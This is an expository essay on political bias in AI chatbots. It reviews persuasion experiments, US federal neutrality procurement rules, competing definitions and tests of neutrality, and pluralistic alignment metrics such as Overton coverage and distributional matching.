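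Users rated even the covert version as slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

Most commercial models are not instructed to persuade users, but they still show the worldviews and national differences described earlier. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such leanings change users' opinions. They had American voters discuss a policy with one of several models. When the researchers instructed a model to argue one side, opinions moved more than 10 percentage points further than in uninstructed conversations. When the same models conversed without instructions, the researchers found no effect, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had defined in advance as meaningful.

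This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a model's influence from its survey answers. But Velez and Aldahoul and their colleagues both measured positions on named policies, and a frame can affect people without changing those positions. A chatbot that answered every question about wages by discussing skills might leave its users' views on basic income unchanged. A default frame also organises the whole answer to a question the user asked, whereas the covert chatbot inserted its argument into conversations about other things. Their results are strong evidence against fears of secret campaigning, but weaker evidence against the worry about frames.

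### Which questions people think to ask

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closest to testing that worry. They asked 200 American participants to write advice on real dilemmas, one of which concerned a better-paid job in a different city from the one the advice-seeker's partner preferred. Before advising on the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think, but not to recommend anything or promote any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma.

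Afterwards everyone rated how important various values were to them. Those who had talked to a model gave more weight than the readers did to personal aims, especially success and status, relative to tradition and concern for others. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. It had almost disappeared after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

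So a conversation can change what people weigh, at least briefly, without anyone arguing for anything. This could happen because, as Rahman and colleagues point out, even a neutral helper chooses which considerations to raise and how long to spend on each. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found the same thing in people who wrote with an opinionated autocomplete. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas it showed them. The woman with the low wage might likewise reject every bad suggestion about retraining, accept a good one, and never consider a union.

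Other evidence comes from science, where researchers choose their questions and their papers record those choices. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports an analysis of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI tools published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied. The scientists chose whether to use AI, and they may have adopted it most readily in subjects that already had plenty of data.

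*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the vocabulary of papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that topics had stayed diverse except in computer science. It attributes the exception to computer scientists' growing interest in AI. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found that American grant proposals with more traces of AI writing resembled recently funded work more closely, in substance as well as phrasing, though the applicants had mostly stayed within their own lines of research.

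None of these studies asked people what they wanted to find out next. A fairly inexpensive experiment could give low-paid workers answers in different frames and then ask them to list the questions they would put to an expert. If those who had read about skills asked less about employers than the others did, the model would have changed their sense of what needs explaining.

### Resistance, choice and older influences

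Participants in the Indian and American experiment accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions they saw, and some of Fisher and colleagues' participants argued with the model when it contradicted them. But people who accepted none of the slanted text about school testing still shifted towards the position it favoured, so rejecting a model's suggestions does not always prevent them from influencing a user's views.

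Users can also switch to another chatbot, and the drop in goodwill that Velez and colleagues measured suggests that some would. But they would have to notice the slant first, and most people given the slanted autocomplete did not. Switching also makes less difference where rival models give similar answers. A model that tends to agree with its users poses the opposite risk, since it would strengthen whatever frame they already had.

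Dominant frames existed before chatbots. Of the 24 Indians who wrote without any AI, 11 chose a public figure who was not Indian. Films, schools and newspapers had reached them long before GPT-4o did. Fisher and colleagues cite extensive research showing that slanted newspapers and television also sway people. Velez and colleagues compare their covert effect with the small effect of a campaign advertisement.

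The influence of schools and newspapers doesn't excuse a chatbot's influence, but it does mean the right measure is how much the chatbot adds. Experiments with random assignment can measure this, because people in every group bring those earlier influences with them. The added effect on policy opinions looks small unless the model argues openly or supplies words as people write. Comparing chatbots with schools is harder, because pupils attend school for ten years or more, while the longest of these experiments gave people a slanted chatbot for eight weeks.

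## Attempts to make chatbots politically neutral

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user asked for those judgements or can easily find out about them.

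### The order and its enforcement

The order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Some of its complaints are about plain errors, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers. But its definition of DEI also includes concepts that people use to explain things, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose the woman who works full time asks a federal agency's chatbot why her colleagues were promoted ahead of her. Even if the evidence for unconscious bias and for her lack of qualifications were equally good, only an answer that mentioned unconscious bias would use a concept the order lists as ideological. So the order's idea of neutrality favours some explanations over others.

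The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) on 11 December. The guidance repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and sets no test that a model must pass. Agencies must ask a seller for the rules on acceptable use, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of any tests for political bias, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government, as China's content rule might require. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

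Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the policy lets sellers evaluate themselves. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the large developers already had contracts. Hickok's organisation and others had complained to OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and responses that appeared to question the Holocaust death toll. By late March the government had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok.

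The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, has since drafted a standard clause for buying AI. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The final version mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government may now test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026),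 a notice from the law firm Wiley Rein.

The Pentagon kept the original wording. In a memo of 20 October, it told its buyers that compliance is mandatory and gave them contract language they can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Companies therefore have to promise neutrality to some federal customers, although nobody has told them how to measure it.

### Whether a chatbot can be neutral

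Neutrality can mean at least three things. A company's procedure is neutral if it applies the same rules to every political viewpoint. Its aim is neutral if it doesn't intend to help any of them. Its chatbot's effect is neutral if people's use of the chatbot doesn't cause any viewpoint to gain or lose support.

A chatbot can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. If it declined every question about wages, it would treat the mill owner and the strikers alike, and its makers might not intend to favour either side. But in a town with one newspaper, its refusals would help the owner. The executive order's ban on "intentionally" encoding judgements is about aim, so it doesn't cover a leaning that a model picked up from its training text without anyone choosing it.

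In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no system can be fully neutral. They point out that the idea of neutrality itself affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility. They also argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderates hold a political position too, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger.

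They also doubt that anyone could verify neutrality, because nobody can fully know what a developer intended or predict all the consequences of an answer. Neutrality is technically difficult too, since training text and human raters bring their own biases. Because models answer partly at random, a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted reply.

These arguments are convincing against anyone who promises neutrality in every sense at once, but weaker against someone who promises only a neutral procedure. When a referee applies the rules equally, the stronger team will usually win, but we don't normally call the referee biased. The point about silence shows that a neutral procedure can have an unequal effect. A company could accept that and still try to make its procedure as fair as possible.

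Fisher and colleagues think neutrality is worth approximating because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds and because it is often hard to know which view is best. They also list reasons not to pursue it too far. Many users prefer a model that shares their opinions, and a model required to present every viewpoint might have to include poor information.

### Eight approximations

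Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques and judge each by whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves users in control. Some techniques apply to a single answer, some to a whole system, and one to all the systems people use. The examples below show what each technique might mean for the woman who asks why she is poor.

| Applies to | Technique | What might happen | What it lacks |
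|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to explain her poverty | Usefulness, user control |
| One answer | Avoidance | It tells her the average rent in her city | Clarity, user control |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable explanation | Safety, clarity |
| One answer | Output transparency | It blames her choices and labels this a conservative view | Safety, fairness |
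| One system | Uniform neutrality | It gives her the same answer as any other user | User control |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It gives her a model that shares her outlook | Safety, fairness |
| One system | System transparency | The company publishes the model's overall leaning | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Different chatbots give her different explanations | Safety, clarity |

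Uniform neutrality comes closest to having everything. Its formal definition is

*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*),

where *M* is the model, *x* is the question, and *K* and *L* are two sets of information about the user. The answer should stay about the same whatever the model knows about the person asking. But a model that told every user that poverty comes from laziness would satisfy this definition perfectly. Uniform treatment prevents flattery and discrimination between users, and it does nothing about a slant that everyone receives.

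Reflective neutrality has the opposite weakness. The woman in the mill town believes she is poor because she is lazy, so a model matched to her outlook would reproduce that belief. Neutrality through diversity would help her more if she consulted several chatbots and their answers differed. The studies of open-ended answers suggest that chatbots differ from one another less than people do.

A chatbot can favor one side even by simply avoiding a question. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. A chatbot that replied with the current share would state a fact, but the user could easily take the answer as an endorsement of that share.

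Reasonable pluralism, which is close to what other researchers call Overton pluralism, has a different difficulty, which is that someone has to decide which explanations are reasonable. The philosopher John Rawls, from whom Fisher and colleagues take the idea, deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague. A company can't leave it vague for long, because its chatbot has to either include or omit the explanation from divine will.

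### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that the people on each side of a controversial question should judge whether a chatbot's answer is neutral. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on each side. He calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a "neutral point of view".

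Suppose a company surveys supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage about two answers. Sixty per cent of each side approve of answer A, while 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents approve of answer B. If the sides are equal in size, both answers average 60% approval, so a company that looked only at the average would have no reason to prefer either. If supporters made up 70% of its users, B would have the higher average, at 68%. Under Stray's rule, A is the better answer in both cases, because the size of each side doesn't count.

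If there is also an answer C, which 80% of supporters and 65% of opponents approve of, a strict demand for equal percentages would still favour A, although both sides like C better. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time. Under that rule, the company compares the lower approval percentage for each answer (60, 40 and 65) and chooses C. This seems the better version, since nobody gains from an answer that both sides like less.

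Survey respondents don't have to agree with an answer to approve of it. An opponent of the minimum wage could approve of a text that also sets out the case for it, as long as the text states her own case fairly. Stray also doesn't want a chatbot that never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but such a model would try to keep people from changing their minds, if necessary by hiding good arguments or lying.

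Stray discusses an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The researchers had told the models to include their own "subjective thoughts". Stray argues that the shift alone doesn't prove bias. He borrows Habermas's phrase for legitimate persuasion, "the unforced force of the better argument", and says we would need to know whether the models persuaded people with good reasons or by leaving something out.

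The result depends on who decides what the sides are. If the company divides people by their opinion on the minimum wage, a believer who thinks poverty is mainly about God's will and the duties of neighbours has no side of her own. Her complaint that the answer leaves out her perspective would be lost among the replies of supporters or opponents. If the company makes believers a third side, only 20% of them might approve of answer A, and another answer would win.

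Adding sides also has drawbacks. Each new side can pull down the lowest figure, so a small group that rejects any answer mentioning its rivals could greatly influence what everyone reads. Somebody also has to decide which groups count, and that decision can't come from a survey of the sides.

Habermas would also have objected that a survey can miss views people no longer voice. In the mill town, it might find almost nobody who blames employers, because people stopped saying so after the owner dismissed the strikers. An answer that blamed only the poor could then get very high approval from every side the survey found. Stray calls his rule a default "in the absence of more specific knowledge", and the history of the strike is knowledge of that kind, but a company that serves a billion people will rarely have it.

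### Two tests with opposite results

Journalists and researchers have meanwhile defined the political sides themselves and tested the chatbots against them. In June 2026, *The Washington Post* asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. In October, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden publicised a study of six models in which five appeared politically moderate. The results for OpenAI were nearly opposite.

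The *Post*'s figures below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* (2026), and the Swedish figures come from *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026).

| Company | Model in the *Post*'s test | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Model in the Swedish study | Issues with mostly neutral texts (of 107) |
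|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 80% | GPT Chat Latest | 77 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 70% | V4 Pro | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 40% | Grok 4.3 | 9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 |

The *Post* also tested Arya, a chatbot that the social media company Gab says it built on Christian values and conservative principles. Arya gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Gemini was the exception, presenting both sides in 93% of its answers.

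Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 appear in both tests. The label "GPT Chat Latest" can refer to different models over time. The Swedish researchers recorded a version dated 5 May 2026, so part of OpenAI's change of rank could be due to a different model. But the tests also differed in almost every other way.

Bruinsma and colleagues took most of their 107 issues from popular online guides that match Swedish voters with parties. They combined each issue with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a social media caption, and worded each request in Swedish in neutral, favourable and unfavourable forms. This made 24,717 requests per model and 148,302 in all. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the texts on a scale from wholly in favour of the proposal to wholly against it, with a separate label for refusals. The researchers have prepared a sample for people to check, but this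 isn't finished.

OpenAI's model usually wrote balanced or descriptive text when the request was neutral. Grok differed from five other chatbots on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, for example, Grok scored 1.2 on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), while the other five averaged about zero. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links Grok's difference to Elon Musk's stated wish to bring it closer to his own views.

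However, the "neutral" requests were not entirely neutral. The paper's example asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a text in favour. No model wrote mostly unfavourable texts on any neutrally worded issue. On average, texts from the five models other than Grok favoured both introducing a third legal gender (0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), though supporters of one generally oppose the other. The models were probably largely following the wording. That makes Grok's opposition to a third legal gender more striking, because it went against the wording.

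Among Sweden's parties, the Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The voter guides score each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no zero. A model that always wrote balanced texts would therefore be between one and two points away from every party, and nearest to the party with the fewest strong positions. The OpenAI model's distances from the parties ranged from 1.52 to 1.78, so they may reflect how strongly the parties hold their positions more than the model's political leaning.

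### What explains the difference

The *Post* told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two models and removed these conditions one at a time. The percentages are the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
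|---|---|---|
| As the *Post* reported | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| None of the *Post*'s instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

This is good evidence that the task explains much of OpenAI's result in the *Post*. Thirty words leave little room to present a second side, and the Swedish study allowed far longer texts. The instructions also included "Do not give the essay a title", and follow-up tests suggested that the word "essay" may have encouraged the models to argue for one position.

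Removing fringe questions is more debatable. The author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one. This excluded questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The rule is a sensible way to decide what counts as a live dispute, but it makes the balance of an answer depend on what two parties' voters currently think. A model that kept giving the same answers could become biased if one party's voters changed their minds about conquest.

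Counting sides also doesn't measure how much weight each side gets. When the author had newer OpenAI and Anthropic models score the remaining answers more strictly, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, though only 10.5% took a solidly left-wing position. Claude showed some preference in 29.5%. So the *Post* exaggerated how often GPT-5.5 omits the other side, but the model seems to lean left on American questions. These scores call for some caution because the judges came from the same two companies as the models they judged, though in a separate check the OpenAI judge's labels matched the *Post*'s in 178 of 180 cases.

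Whether a chatbot looks neutral also depends on the country. Universal public health care is a left-wing demand in the United States but the existing system in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an American study with a similar method found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the models look more moderate in Sweden partly because Swedish politics is further to the left.

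Testing models in another country does not always make them look neutral. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a test in which researchers asked models to take positions on statements from Danish voter guides instead of writing texts about them. Denmark resembles Sweden politically, so the different verdict is probably due partly to the task, since a model that has to pick a position can't write a balanced essay.

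The two main tests both place Grok to the right of its rivals and differ mainly in where they put the centre, so their findings are closer than their headlines suggest. In the *Post*'s test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, though its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. It took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, where it also stood out in the Swedish test.

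### The companies' own tests

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and some emotionally charged with a left or right slant. OpenAI chose open-ended questions because multiple-choice questionnaires cover only a narrow part of ordinary use. It scored the answers for faults such as presenting an opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, or intensifying the user's slant. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models.

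OpenAI found that its models stayed close to neutral on calm questions but showed more bias on charged ones, especially those from the left. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, replied that it had got biased answers from neutral questions. For example, it asked which party was more responsible for that year's government shutdown and demanded a one-word answer. The question contains no emotional language, but the only one-word answer that could have been balanced was a refusal. The format was therefore partly responsible for the imbalance, as with the *Post*'s 30 words.

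Anthropic published a different kind of test in November 2025. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in political direction, such as one to argue that a higher minimum wage helps the poor and one to argue that it hurts them. A grading model compared the two replies in each pair. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a hesitant list for the other would fail, even if each reply looked acceptable alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

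Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, reports that Anthropic trains Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a political view so well that people who hold it would recognise it as their own. Stray's survey would measure something similar, except that Anthropic had a model judge the answers. Anthropic also released its data so that competitors could check the results.

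The scores depend partly on which model grades the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares grading by Claude with grading by an OpenAI model. As a grader, Claude failed some pairs in which both sides had received helpful answers but one answer had better evidence or a clearer structure. The OpenAI model was apparently less strict about this. The top four scores are within three points of one another, so their order probably means little. Llama 4's much lower score is harder to attribute to the choice of grader.

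Paired requests test whether a model's procedure is neutral, but they don't show what it writes when nobody has asked for a side, which is what the *Post* and the Swedish researchers wanted to know. Grok 4 did very well on Anthropic's pairs, and Grok 4.3 still stood out in the Swedish study. These results are compatible, because a model can argue equally well for both sides and still favour one when it isn't asked to take a side. In the Swedish study, too, Grok followed explicit instructions to argue for or against a proposal more than 90% of the time.

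### Gadamer's objection and degrees of neutrality

Gadamer replied to the Enlightenment that the demand to give up prejudices is itself a prejudice, and the same is true of the demand for a politically neutral chatbot. People who want neutrality usually assume that a political question has two or more respectable sides, that a fair speaker describes them all and withholds her own opinion, and that each reader should then decide for herself. These assumptions have a history in liberal political thought and in journalism, and a devout user may not share them. If a chatbot lists God's will beside the housing shortage as one possible explanation of poverty, she may feel that treating her belief as one opinion among several already rejects it.

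The assumptions may still be right. A company that serves people of many faiths and parties has good reasons to favour tolerance. But it would have to defend tolerance as a value it holds, and could not present it as the absence of values.

Fisher and colleagues respond to the objection that neutrality is impossible by quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz, who said that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Suppose one chatbot tells the woman only that she should retrain. Another also mentions wages and rents, and a third adds what her religion might say about her neighbours' duties. All three make assumptions, but the third is plainly less one-sided than the first, and people can see this without having a perfectly neutral answer for comparison.

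The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which people found a model's answers less biased and better when researchers had told it to be neutral. Asked about the death penalty, one model had written only that abolition promotes fairness. When told to be neutral, a Google model wrote that Americans disagree and gave strong arguments from both sides.

Comparing degrees of neutrality still requires a scale, and the results of the 2026 tests depended heavily on which one was used. OpenAI's model was the least balanced of six on the *Post*'s scale and the most balanced of six on the Swedish one. A company could train its model to score better on either scale, but the answers might improve only in what that scale measures. Because the tests take their sides from political parties, an answer about poverty that gave equal space to personal choices and to employers would count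 as balanced in most of them, whether or not it mentioned religion.

Gadamer advised people to be aware of their bias. The executive order comes close to this when it allows ideological judgements that users can easily find out about, and lets companies comply by publishing a model's standing instructions. Disclosure can help, since people who saw a chatbot's instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment were persuaded only about half as much as those who didn't. But if a company's staff and test questions share an assumption, the company won't know to disclose it, and will probably need readers with other assumptions to point it out.

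## Models trained to give several views, or the view of a chosen group

A company that can't make its chatbot neutral could instead have it represent the different views people hold, an approach researchers call pluralistic alignment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* contrasts this with a "Silicon Valley default", a single set of preferences for everyone. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions of pluralistic alignment in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), and later researchers have mostly kept their terms.

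In Overton pluralism, one answer contains every reasonable view of the question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions people treat as acceptable in public debate. The woman who asks why she is poor when she works full time would get a single reply that offers her choices, her employer, her rent and God's will as explanations. In steerable pluralism, the chatbot answers faithfully from a specified perspective, so a church's chatbot would explain her poverty as the church does. In distributional pluralism, the chatbot gives each answer as often as a given population does. If 30% of Americans blamed poverty on bad choices, about 30 users in every 100 would get that explanation.

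Only Overton pluralism shows each user that people disagree. A steerable or distributional system can represent many views across all its users while showing each user only one.

### Coverage and validity

To score an answer for Overton pluralism, researchers need a list of the reasonable views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, take the list from people, who say what they believe or which positions they find defensible. If *H* is the set of views that people support and *M* is the set that the model gives, then

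coverage = |*H* ∩ *M*| ÷ |*H*|

validity = |*H* ∩ *M*| ÷ |*M*|,

where |*H* ∩ *M*| is the number of views in both sets. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model mentions, and validity is the share of the model's views that people hold.

Suppose people in a survey support five explanations of why full-time workers are poor: bad choices, low pay, a shortage of homes, bad luck and God's will. A model gives the first three and a fourth, falling birth rates, which nobody in the survey mentioned. Three explanations match, so coverage is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 and validity is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

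Either score can be misleading on its own. A model that listed twenty explanations, including all five from the survey, would have perfect coverage but a validity of only 0.25. A model that mentioned only bad choices would have perfect validity but a coverage of 0.2. The scores also depend on how researchers count views. If they split "low pay" into "greedy employers" and "weak unions", and the model had mentioned only employers, its coverage would fall to 0.5 for the same answer.

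These scores share a weakness with Stray's survey, which would miss views that people in the mill town stopped voicing after the strike. Suppose a survey there finds only two explanations of poverty, laziness and bad luck. A model that offers only these explanations scores 1 on both coverage and validity, although it omits the suppressed view that the owner has held wages down since the strike. If the model adds that view, its coverage stays at 1 but its validity falls to 0.67, even if the mill's accounts support it.

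Wu and Bodhwani recognise part of this problem. They point out that respondents can choose only from the views they are offered, and that training can't recover views nobody collected. They advise researchers to look for views that models usually leave out. In the mill town, that might mean finding strikers who moved away or reading union leaflets from before the dismissals, since a larger survey of current residents would probably return the same two explanations.

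The original definition of "reasonable" can include the strikers' view. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition, under which an answer is reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. An explanation that no resident will voice could therefore count as reasonable on the evidence of the mill's accounts. But a survey measures only agreement, so a benchmark built on one leaves out evidence, the part of the definition that matters most where people are afraid to speak.

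### The Overton benchmark

Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured how much of the Overton window eight models cover in the United States. They recruited 1,208 Americans who resembled the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about political disputes and 45 about subjects such as work, religion and family. For each of the three questions they were given, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

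A program then grouped the people who had voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as one view. A model covered a view if the people in that group gave the model's answer an average rating of at least 4, which meant "mostly represented". On gun control, there were six groups. One, with about 61% of participants, wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and another, with about 5%, held a mixed position. An answer that satisfied only these two groups would score 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. A second version of the score weights each group by its size, and would give the same answer 0.66.

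The models' unweighted scores averaged 0.39 out of 1 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. A model that satisfied exactly one group on every question would have scored 0.17, so the models typically satisfied a little over two groups in six. When the researchers counted a view as covered if at least one of the eight models had covered it, the score rose to 0.69, which means that a user who consulted all eight chatbots would still have missed almost a third of the views.

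No model did well on every kind of question. DeepSeek V3 had the highest score overall but the lowest on the political questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions and last on the others when the scoring took group size into account.

The scores probably understate how many views the models mention because, like Stray's test of maximum equal approval, they measure whether people feel represented by an answer. Someone might give a 3 to a reply that states her view fairly, because the rest of it describes four views she rejects. This could help explain why seven of the eight models had weighted scores below 0.52, the score for an answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest another reason, that large groups give more varied ratings. The scores for small groups rest on very few ratings. Only about 60 people answered each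 question, so a view held by 5% of them was represented by about three people.

The researchers also compared coverage with political neutrality. For the 15 political questions, an earlier study had asked people which of two answers favoured a party more. Among the seven models in both studies, the more neutral ones tended to cover fewer views (a correlation of −0.41). o4-mini covered the most views, although the earlier study had ranked it the second most slanted model. A model can look neutral by writing one bland, centrist answer that represents no committed side, while one that sets out several views can still seem biased, perhaps because it gives one of them more space.

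*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites this correlation as proof that pluralism differs from centrism. With only seven models, a correlation of this size would often arise by chance, so it can't prove the difference. But the two do differ, because a reply that said only that poverty has many causes and that reasonable people disagree would favour no party without giving any explanation that anyone holds.

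Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings on the political questions. Its predictions put the models in nearly the same order as the real ratings did (a rank correlation of 0.88). They were less reliable for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.33 with the predicted ratings and 0.23 with the real ones.

### Training a model to cover more views

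Developers can also use coverage as a training signal. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to give several views without being asked.

1. They began with ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with several perspectives on each. An OpenAI model had written the perspectives, and people had checked them. Fu and colleagues removed duplicates and used a language model to add perspectives where a situation had fewer than five.
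2. They taught the model a format, a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary, using 16,000 examples that a larger model had written.
3. The model then wrote several answers to each of 12,000 prompts, and a program scored every answer. Up to 1.5 points depended on how many of the reference perspectives it covered, up to 0.3 on whether its perspectives differed from one another, and up to 0.2 on its format.
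4. Training made the answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely, and the others less likely.

To measure coverage, the program had to recognise the same perspective in different words. At first it often matched several of the model's sentences to one reference perspective, so Fu and colleagues allowed each perspective only one match. On their own test, for situations with five perspectives, a model trained without this rule scored 39.4 out of 100, compared with 54.6 with the rule.

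The table compares their largest trained model, Qwen3-8B, with other systems. Their own test measures how strongly an answer implies the reference perspectives, and the last column gives scores on an adjusted version of the Overton benchmark.

| System | How it came to give several views | Own test (of 100) | Overton benchmark (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Instructions in the prompt | 27.3 | 0.337 |
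| Qwen3-8B | Training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions in the prompt | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions in the prompt | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Six models trained on different communities' texts | A further model combined their answers | 39.2 | 0.389 |

The training clearly helped Qwen3-8B on both tests. Its lead over GPT-5.4 on the researchers' own test is less impressive, because that test uses the kind of perspectives Qwen3-8B was trained on. On the outside benchmark, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with only an instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored that benchmark, so these numbers aren't comparable with the 0.35 to 0.41 from people's ratings.

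Without the small reward for distinct perspectives, the answers kept getting longer after about twenty training steps instead of levelling off, because the model padded them to gain coverage. But when Fu and colleagues gave distinctness as much weight as coverage, the score for situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

The reward does not measure validity, so the model loses no points for a perspective that nobody holds, as long as it differs from the others on the list. A language model generated most of the reference list, although people checked it, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the list may favour the values of majority groups. A reviewer can remove a bad explanation of poverty but is less likely to notice that a good one is missing, so this method could train a small model to reproduce a larger model's omissions.

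### Matching a population

The formal target of distributional pluralism, as Wu and Bodhwani write it, is

*P*<sub>M</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*<sub>H</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*),

where *x* is a question, *y* an answer and *g* a group of people. The probability that the model gives an answer should be close to the share of the group that gives it.

A model can match the overall distribution of views in a population while misrepresenting the groups within it. Suppose a country has two equally large groups, and 80% of one and 20% of the other favour low pay as the explanation of poverty. Across the country, 50% favour it. A model that swapped the two groups' figures would still match the national figure exactly.

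A model can also omit a view entirely even when its measured error is small. One common measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and people's shares. If people divide 70%, 20% and 10% among three explanations and the model divides 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives the explanation that one person in ten holds.

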